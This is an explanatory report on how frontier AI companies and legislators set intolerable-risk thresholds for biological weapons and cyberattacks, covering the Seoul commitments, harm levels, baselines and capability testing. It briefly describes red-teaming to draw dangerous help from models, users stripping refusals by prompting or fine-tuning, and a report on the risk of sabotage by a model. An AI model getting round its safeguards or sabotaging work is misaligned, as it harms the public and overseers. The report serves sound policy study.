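# Intolerable-risk thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks: bioweapons and cyberattacks

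## The 2024 promise and the terms it depends on

An intolerable-risk threshold is the point at which a severe risk from an AI model becomes unacceptable unless someone reduces it. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier" models) set these thresholds for themselves in public documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most appeared after the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an agreement that the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit.

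Sixteen companies signed that day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. DeepSeek and Alibaba have never signed.

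### What the companies promised

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and those on thresholds list four tasks for each company.

The company must set a threshold at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations that would exceed it. It must then test its models against the threshold before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and monitor how close they are to it.

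The company must also set out how it will find and apply safeguards that keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's controls. If the safeguards fall short, in the extreme case the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

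Each task depends on the one before it. A company that has not set a threshold has nothing to test against, and a company with weak tests will not know when its safeguards are required. The promise to stop comes last and depends on the success of all the earlier tasks.

The promise is also weaker than its best-known phrase suggests. Each company decides what counts as intolerable. It should take input from its home government, but again only "as appropriate". Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. There is no penalty for breaking any of these commitments. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany a voluntary pledge.

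### The basic terms

The frameworks share a few terms, and an everyday example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a hardware shop is about to stock an electric lock-picking machine that locksmiths want and burglars will want too.

The shop's *safety framework* is a document that states which misuses the shop worries about, how much harm it will accept, and what it will do if the machine seems likely to cause more. To write it, the shop has to imagine a burglary step by step: somebody with no training buys the machine, finds an empty house, gets through the front door, deals with the alarm and sells the silver. This sequence is a *threat model*. It is useful because it shows which steps the machine helps with, which in this case include opening the door but not dealing with the alarm.

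*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the machine than with the other tools available. If a novice opens one door in ten with an ordinary pick and nine in ten with the machine, the uplift is large. *Marginal risk* is the additional burglary the town suffers because the shop sells the machine. It also depends on the number of would-be burglars, so a large uplift can add less risk in a town with almost none than a slight uplift adds in a town with thousands.

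Both quantities need a baseline, and a company can make its numbers look small by picking a convenient one. If two companies have equally dangerous models and each uses the other's as its baseline, each can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes baselines that rule out this argument. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI.

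Selling only to licensed locksmiths is a *safeguard*, and so is a strong bolt on the stockroom. Company documents usually call these "mitigations". Some burglars will still forge a licence, and the burglaries they commit are the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

Finally, the shop has to state its limit. It could say that it will tolerate no more than one extra burglary a year per thousand homes. That is a *risk threshold*, because it specifies a likelihood and a size of harm. But nobody can count the burglaries before the machine goes on sale, so the shop may prefer a *capability threshold*, such as "a novice can open a standard front door in under a minute", which it can check on a test door in an afternoon. How well the capability stands in for the risk depends on the threat model that connects them.

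The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by their safeguards or by the setting in which they deploy the model. The labels in company documents are a poor guide to whether a company has chosen capability or risk thresholds. Meta calls its thresholds "risk thresholds", but they depend on whether a model would enable somebody to carry out a particular attack, which is much closer to a test of capability than to an estimate of risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) nevertheless distinguishes Meta from the other companies because of the label.

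A company can develop a model that passes a capability threshold without breaking the central promise. According to AGORA's text, it may continue developing and deploying if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below the risk threshold. A company can therefore keep its promise while releasing a model with a dangerous capability, depending on how good the safeguards are and who judges them.

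### Who has published a framework

METR introduced the idea in 2023, before the summit, and that September Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties building more capable models to stronger protections. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, these three documents inspired the Seoul commitments. The commitments added common wording, more companies and a requirement that signatories publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

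Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025, the date of METR's comparison. The table draws on that comparison to show which of them had the parts that matter most here. A "no" means METR did not find the element.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
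| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cohere | no | no | no | no | malware |
| G42 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Magic | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Naver | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Nvidia | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
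| xAI | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only six of the twenty companies had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment and development, although all twenty had promised roughly this. Four of the six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies in the index twice a year.

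The other eight signatories missed the deadline. METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute checked nine large developers again in June 2026 and found that Mistral and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai) still had not published a framework, two years after they signed.

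The companies that did publish frameworks keep revising them. METR's running list, *Published company policies*, includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, and five of the nine date from February 2026 or later. Meta now has an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, already in its second version. To judge whether a company honoured a threshold, a reader must first find out which version applied on the day the model came out.

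### The thresholds that governments were going to share

On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The text, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), commits the signatories to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, with "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The statement lists chemical and biological weapons and models that evade human oversight among these severe risks, but does not mention cyberattacks.

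The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made a stronger claim than the statement: that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would together set the level at which a risk becomes severe. If both sets of thresholds had been produced, outsiders could have compared a company's threshold with the governments' to see whether it was lax.

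Only the companies delivered their half of the promise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that they had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and described the result as a "fragmented threshold landscape". This matters in practice because one company's protections do less good if its competitors lack comparable ones, as the same paper points out. For example, a person refused by one model can try another.

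Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal weight, but the rules, as METR quotes them, leave each company to decide where its thresholds lie. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, each signatory must define its own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use.

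The latest American agreement did not fill the gap either. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes its contents as internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by a board committee, with no means of enforcement. That description does not include a shared threshold for any risk.

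### Why biological weapons and cyberattacks

Biological weapons and cyberattacks are the two dangers that the frameworks in the table cover most often. Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks in some form, though Cohere's covers only malware.

Companies most likely chose bioweapons and cyberattacks because they can test whether a model makes either easier. In both cases, a lack of skill is a large part of what stops attackers, and a language model can supply that skill. A company can therefore write down a threat model, find the steps where attackers usually get stuck, and test whether its model helps with those steps. This is much harder for a diffuse harm such as the slow erosion of trust in news. Biological weapons are also the subject of decades of treaty law, which the ministers in Seoul cited, so no company had to argue that a biological attack would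 be bad.

Biological attacks and cyberattacks pose very different risks. Biological attacks are very rare, but the worst could kill enormous numbers of people. Cyberattacks happen all the time, and OpenAI's regular reports on misuse of its models, which the Future of Life Institute catalogues, already describe phishing and malware writing. Most cyberattacks cause losses of money or data but no deaths, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid could do far more harm.

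Some invented figures show how this affects a threshold. Suppose the chance of a deliberate outbreak that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a new model doubles it to 2 in 1,000. The model has added a thousand expected deaths a year (0.001 × 1,000,000). But no such outbreak would happen in 998 years out of 1,000, so the company could not use the record of past attacks to check whether its estimate was right, or even within a factor of ten. Now suppose there are a million computer break-ins a year at an average cost of $10,000, and the model increases the number by 5 percent. That adds 50,000 break-ins and $500 million in losses a year. Insurers might notice the increase within months, even if they struggled to prove that the model caused it.

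For biological weapons, the company has to act on a risk estimate it can hardly check, because clear evidence might come only from a catastrophe. Evidence about cyberattacks is plentiful, but they already cause harm without the model's help. A rule of "no attacks with our model's help" would be broken almost immediately, so the company has to say how much of an increase is too much. It also has to account for defenders, who use the same skills to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

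## Deciding how much harm is too much

Before testing a model, a company has to decide how large a harm it is worried about and how likely that harm can become before the company stops. Companies and legislators have published several figures for the size, but almost none for the likelihood.

### The size of the harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. OpenAI suggests using the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

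California lawmakers chose a much lower level. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. An earlier draft put the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee's summary. In its findings at the head of the act, the legislature gave no reason for choosing 50.

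New York now uses the same definition as California, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), gives the act's threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, but that is out of date because legislators have since amended the act.

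OpenAI uses two harm levels. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian law and the European code of practice. This document sets the level at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI's older framework, which refers to "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, remains "the foundation" for the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026). If those phrases mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the older level is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses. An attack that killed 300 people would meet the newer level but not the older one.

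Yet both documents define the biological capability that triggers safeguards in almost the same words, as meaningful help to a novice in making a known biological or chemical threat. The same capability threshold could suit both harm levels if a novice with that help would probably kill thousands. But the company cut its harm level by a factor of 40 without changing the capability threshold, so the harm level probably had little influence on where the threshold was set.

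Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives no figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company handles statutory definitions in separate documents. The closest the policy comes to a quantity is a footnote on novel biological and chemical weapons, which sets the level at consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

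| Document | People | Money | Likelihood | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | no figure | tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | more than 50 dead | $1 billion | no figure | tools of 2021 (for novices making known weapons) |
| California and New York laws | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | "foreseeable and material" | information public from a source other than a foundation model |
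| Anthropic, version 3.4 | no figure; COVID-19 for novel weapons | no figure | "significantly more likely" | best models of 2023 (for novel weapons) |

The wording of the laws matters as much as the numbers, particularly for cyberattacks. California's definition covers a biological attack if the model gave a person expert-level help, but a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a $2 billion attack therefore appears to fall outside that part of the definition. The harm must also come from a single incident. A thousand break-ins costing $5 million each would total $5 billion, but each would fall far below the limit unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. In New York, the amending bill as introduced (the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) does not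 count a fall in share value as property damage, although this may be a large part of what a hacked company loses.

### The likelihood

None of these definitions includes a probability. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a paper from the nonprofit SaferAI, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would accept. Each developer implicitly accepts some risk when it decides how much protection is enough, but outsiders mostly cannot work out how much. Google DeepMind (2025) has since described its risk assessments as including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". That is a useful promise to decide whether each model's risk is acceptable, but it does not give outsiders a limit to check the decision against.

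Other dangerous industries do have numerical limits on risk. Campos and colleagues cite American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They argue that regulators should also set the limits for AI, through a democratic process. Until they do, companies should state their own limits, consult the public and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

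British nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk of a member of the public dying. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), they consider the risk unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

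These numerical limits are less scientific than their precision suggests. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from another industry or country, and few systematically compared costs and benefits. The acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, a 100,000-fold difference. An AI company that wants to borrow a limit could pick whichever one is convenient.

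A numerical threshold also needs a time period and a geographic area. Aviation risk is measured per flight hour and nuclear risk per reactor year. An annual limit would suit a company's business cycle, but a weapons programme can take several years, and a twelve-month window could miss it entirely. American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a plant, but there is no comparable radius for a model with customers everywhere.

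Campos and colleagues offer two sample limits for AI. One is at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The other, from an example they label fictional, is less than a 1 percent chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. They do not propose that anyone adopt these figures, which are strikingly loose compared with the limits for reactors and aircraft.

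### A worked example

The simplest way to combine size and likelihood is to calculate expected deaths:

*Extra expected deaths a year = number of people trying × rise in chance of success × deaths per success*

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year try to carry out a biological attack, a new model raises each person's chance of success by 0.001, and each successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 100 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year. If it instead raised the chance of success by 0.0001 or 0.01, it would add 100 or 10,000 expected deaths a year.

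| Rise in chance of success | Extra successful attacks | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | one in 100 years | 100 |
| 0.001 | one in 10 years | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | one a year | 10,000 |

No company can tell these rows apart. If 5,000 volunteers attempted the whole task with the model's help, a rise of 0.001 in the probability of success would produce about five extra successes, and no company can let volunteers attempt the whole task. AI companies also generally don't know how many people are trying, though intelligence agencies may have some idea. A company that published the middle row would be announcing that it accepts a thousand deaths a year, based on a guess that could be ten times too high or too low. These problems help explain why companies prefer words like "significantly" to numbers.

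The risk in the middle row is also far above the limits used in other industries. The British rules for dangerous substances, which are at the lenient end of the range above, treat an accident that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable if it is more likely than 1 in 10,000 per year. The event in the middle row would kill ten times as many people, and its likelihood is a thousand times that limit. To stay under the British limit, the model could raise each person's chance of success by no more than one in a million, which is too small a change for any experiment to detect.

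The calculation is still worth doing because it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks ten people a year are trying, rather than a hundred, can divide the answer by ten. But the expected value is the same for a certain loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-ten chance of losing 10,000, though a society may fear one much more than the other. So regulators usually set several pairs of likelihood and severity, with a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

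### Compute, capability or risk

A company or a legislature can avoid the sum by putting the limit on something easier to measure.

The easiest threshold to apply is one based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and there is little room to dispute the figure afterwards. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because it only loosely predicts a model's capabilities, which in turn only loosely predict harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. California uses it this way. Its threshold determines which developers the law covers, and exceeding it doesn't mean a model is too dangerous to release.

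Capability is closer to the harm, and a company can test for it. But a capability threshold doesn't account for how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, or how well society has prepared. When Koessler and colleagues examined the company frameworks in 2024, they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely the disaster was. A threshold set this way can be too strict if something else would stop the attack. A company can also end up with a strict limit for one danger and a lax one for another without being able to notice the inconsistency.

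A risk threshold is defined in terms of the harm itself, and the paper makes several arguments for it. The same unit, such as deaths per year, can apply to biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company with a finished model waiting for release to decide that the estimated risk is acceptable after all. A risk threshold also does not commit anyone to particular safeguards, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

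The main objection, which the worked example illustrates, is that the estimates are very unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and with so much uncertainty it can do so without lying. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single person can control the overall estimate, or having regulators check the result. Setting a limit also requires deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be, and people will not easily agree on either. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions whenever they release a model, without saying so.

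They recommend a compromise. A company should first define a risk threshold, then use a threat model to work out which capabilities would push the risk over it, and make these its capability thresholds. The company should base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several until those estimates improve. In the long run, regulators should set the risk thresholds, because they have the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk the public should accept.

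If nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of ten, a capability threshold based on the estimate will also be wrong by some unknown amount. Setting the threshold this way still has two advantages. The company makes its guess before it knows which answer would delay a product, and in a form that outsiders can criticise. Campos and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the accepted risk, the capability and the strength of the safeguards depend on one another, so that fixing any two determines the third. They concede that linking a test score to a quantity of risk is still difficult with current methods.

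### Setting a limit without good data

A company that sets a limit now has to do so with these poor estimates. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

Much of Raman and colleagues' advice is to leave a margin between the limit and the outcome a company fears. A company worried about a model that matches a human expert in weapons work might set its limit halfway to expert level, especially if it intends to publish the weights. They say a company should act when the increase in risk is "substantial" and not wait until it is severe. It should also consider which end of an uncertain estimate to compare with the limit. Suppose a company will tolerate a rise of 10 percentage points in novices' success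 rate, and its study finds a rise of 5 points, with a plausible range from 0 to 12. Because the top of the range is over the limit, Raman and colleagues would have the company collect more data before concluding that the model is under it.

They also want some thresholds set without counting safeguards, since users can often get around a model's refusals through prompting or remove them through further training. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which allow a company to count its safeguards before deciding whether a risk is intolerable. They suggest setting a firm threshold earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because a software company can often patch a flaw in days, whereas new physical defences against a pathogen take far longer and cost more.

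According to the paper, however, a small increase in capability need not stop a release, though it should prompt further investigation and more work on safeguards. A company that looks hard for small increases will find some, and if every detectable increase were intolerable, companies would have a reason to stop looking.

The recommendations are weakest on the actual limits. For biological and similar weapons, Raman and colleagues propose a threshold that a model would cross if it were "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. They define "substantial" as more than detectable, which leaves a great deal of room for interpretation. They acknowledge that an ideal threshold would also state a risk tolerance and a likelihood. They do not think companies should set those numbers alone, and they cite a survey of AI experts in which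 between 51 and 78 percent agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

### The rising baseline

A limit on the risk a model adds depends on the baseline used for comparison. The case for comparing a model with existing tools is strong. If a library book contains the same instructions, withholding them from a chatbot's users protects nobody. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues based a 2024 framework on this comparison. As Raman and colleagues describe it, an assessor should identify the existing threats and defences for each kind of risk, then ask what a foundation model adds. Without this comparison, an assessor can easily mistake an alarming answer from a model for a new danger.

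Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk where AI makes an existing danger worse, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms. A 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they point out that nobody has settled whether the baseline includes other AI models, and if so, whose.

To illustrate the problem with the worked example's figures, suppose every company accepts up to 150 extra expected deaths a year, measured against the best model already available. Ten companies release models in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.0001 over the last, which adds 100 expected deaths a year. All ten models pass, but together they add 1,000. If the increase were measured from a fixed baseline before the first release, the second model would fail because the total would already be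 200. Raman and colleagues call this kind of comparison a slippery slope and reject the idea that an existing, uncontrolled risk can excuse a new one.

Defenders of the moving baseline can reasonably reply that a fixed baseline can overstate the harm a new model adds. Suppose an eleventh company has a model exactly as capable as the tenth company's. A fixed baseline attributes 1,000 deaths a year to it, but an attacker can already use the tenth model, so blocking the eleventh might save nobody while depriving its customers of something useful. This problem gets worse as the baseline year recedes, and a comparison with 2021 no longer reflects the tools attackers already have.

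But the reply depends on the tenth model staying available in its present form. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it or improve its safeguards. If another model is just as helpful, attackers can switch to it, and the first company's improvement achieves little. So the eleventh release does some harm even if it adds no new capability, because it makes the existing risk harder to reverse. The point is strongest for models with published weights, which nobody can effectively recall.

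Current practice mixes the two approaches. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, but Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic compares novel-weapons capabilities with a world that has only the best models of 2023. It no longer promises to follow its full recommendations for the industry unilaterally, arguing that a company that pauses alone may let less careful developers take the lead.

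California's lawmakers found a neater solution, at least for information. A developer does not have to count the risk from information that is already public in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". It therefore cannot exclude a risk just because a competitor's chatbot already provides similar information.

Companies should probably compare each model with both a fixed baseline and the models currently available, and publish both results. The first comparison shows whether the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and the second shows how much difference its release makes. If a company reports only the comparison with its rivals, readers can't see how much the capabilities of all these models have changed since the fixed baseline.

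### Whether benefits should count

Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but that regulators should advise on how to weigh risks below that level against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think a larger benefit can justify a higher limit. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because even if "intolerable" means that nothing could justify the risk, somebody still has to decide where intolerable begins and can consider benefits when doing so.

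Regulators in other industries have considered benefits when setting risk thresholds. American nuclear regulators compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, the competing source of electricity. Maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that this method would suit AI badly because revenue would miss benefits such as basic scientific discoveries. Revenue also goes to the company, while the deaths in the worked example would mostly be among people who had no say in the release.

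Anthropic now promises to publish its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. That reasoning depends on which benefits the company counts. Almost any estimate of risk will look small beside the total value of a general-purpose model, but the benefit at stake is usually much smaller than that, because the choice is rarely between the whole model and nothing. For example, Anthropic's safeguards block some biological questions for most users and make exceptions for trusted ones. The benefit to weigh against a possible epidemic is then only what users lose because of the block, such as a delay for a scientist who has to apply for access.

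A company that weighs benefits only after a model has failed is moving the limit. It can avoid this by weighing them when it sets the limit, before it knows which models will pass.

### Signs of a badly set limit

A reader can test a framework by trying to calculate expected deaths from it. The framework need not give exact inputs, but it should make clear what kind of number each input is. If it describes the harm only as "catastrophic", two employees could reasonably disagree about whether an attack that killed 200 people would count. If it gives a number of deaths but says only that the model must not make them "significantly" more likely, the reader also needs to know how large an increase counts as significant, which frameworks often don't say.

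A missing baseline is just as serious a problem, and so is a baseline such as "currently available tools", which changes every time a competitor releases a model. Tying the baseline to a specific year avoids this. It also matters whether the limit applies to each incident or to the total harm in a year, since a per-incident limit can leave out most cybercrime.

Other faults are visible only when the reader compares documents. A company may use one harm level for its own purposes and another to comply with the law, without explaining which one governs a release. It may change the harm level without changing any capability threshold. The dates may also show that a company loosened its limit shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded the old one, in which case it needs to give a good reason for the change.

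## Turning a level of harm into a capability that can be tested

No test can count extra deaths per year, so a company that has decided how much harm is too much has to work backwards from the harm to an attack that would cause it, and from the attack to something a model would have to be good at. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how the forum's members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, do this.

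### From an attack to a test

The company starts by writing a threat model. Analysts can begin with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help someone cause it. They can also begin with what models already do well and ask how someone might misuse those abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining the two approaches. A finished threat model specifies the attacker as well as the attack, because the choice of test depends on the attacker. For a novice making a known weapon, the company needs to know how far novices get with the model's help. For a skilled team making a novel weapon, it needs to know whether the model can replace a specialist the team can't hire.

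Next, the company looks for the steps that stop most attackers today, often called bottlenecks. A model that helps only with the easy steps adds little risk. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, xAI (2025) listed four groups of critical steps for biological and chemical weapons: planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials and carrying out certain laboratory methods. It drew up the list with outside specialists, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It was still trying to write a similar list for cyberattacks, which is probably harder because hackers can often go round a defence they can't get through.

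The company then describes the capability that would remove a bottleneck, which the forum calls an enabling capability threshold. The forum's report quotes an example from Meta, "PhD level proficiency in biology", which is too broad to be much use to a tester because it specifies neither a task nor whom the model would help. A template that METR wrote for companies following the European code of practice is more precise. Its sample cyber threshold is a model that can carry out attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale of a state's operations, at no more than the cost of human experts. The cost matters because few attackers would want a model that cost ten times as much as a team of hackers, and testers can check it by adding up the computing bill.

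The next step is testing, which has to use harmless substitutes for the real thing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model in September 2026, describes an exercise in which biologists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. This takes planning skills similar to those an attacker would need. Some substitutes turn out to be poor. Anthropic intends to drop a test in which models design DNA that would get past suppliers' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the design would work in a laboratory.

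Finally, the company should decide which result will trigger action before it sees any results. Anthropic does set marks in advance. For example, it considers a score on a practical virology question set notable if it reaches the average of human experts. But a notable score does not oblige the company to act. Mythos 5.1 passed at least one advance mark on each of two automated tests for novel weapons, and Anthropic still judged it to be below the novel-weapons threshold, mainly because experts found its ideas unoriginal and its judgement poor. This was defensible, since the company had called those tests necessary but insufficient. But nobody outside the company could have worked out beforehand what result would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's verdict on the next model but also complained that the scores had gone up again and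 the company had not explained how high they would have to go.

### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test is a question set, which a company can run on every version of a model. Automated tasks demand more of the model, which has to use tools to reach a result that a program can check. Cybench, one of the tests in xAI's 2025 framework, has 40 professional-level hacking challenges. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and grade what they receive. Anthropic's graders score this help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The most expensive test is a controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare their results.

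| Test | What a poor result suggests | What a good result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model lacks the knowledge, so costlier tests may be unnecessary | It knows the facts, but may not be able to guide anyone through the work |
| Automated task | It can't do this step alone, though a person working with it might | It can do this step under test conditions |
| Expert red-teaming | These experts could not get much help in the time they had | It can help an expert, but a novice may not know what to ask |
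| Controlled trial | Any uplift for these people on this task is too small for the trial to detect | It helps real people with this task |

Only the controlled trial measures uplift directly. Experts can't easily substitute for novices, because they notice when the model is wrong. Anthropic's red-teamers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

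Trials also need a lot of people. Suppose 20 novices work with a model and 20 without, and six succeed in the first group but only two in the second. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but a gap this large in either direction would appear by chance almost a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. A company could truthfully report "no significant uplift" from such a trial, but readers would learn very little from it. Because trials take so much effort, Anthropic may skip them for models that are no more capable than earlier ones.

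### Ruling a capability out

A single success shows that a model can do a task, but even many failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

A rule-out test avoids this problem by measuring something easier than the capability the company is worried about. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is very unlikely to guide a novice through months of it, so the company can stop testing there. If the model answers the questions well, the company has learned only that it needs a harder test.

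Eventually a model passes all the easy tests, and the hard ones are too slow or too ambiguous to show whether it has crossed the threshold. The company can then treat the model as over the threshold as a precaution, without proof. Anthropic, for example, finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons, so it applies the safeguards anyway. This is the right choice when the safeguards already exist, because wrongly clearing the model could contribute to an epidemic, while blocking requests unnecessarily inconveniences some biologists.

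Under this policy, outsiders learn less about what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the corresponding protections are in place.

Precaution is also harder when the next set of safeguards is expensive or doesn't exist yet. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It took a similar middle course with Mythos 5.1, restricting access to more kinds of biological help without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

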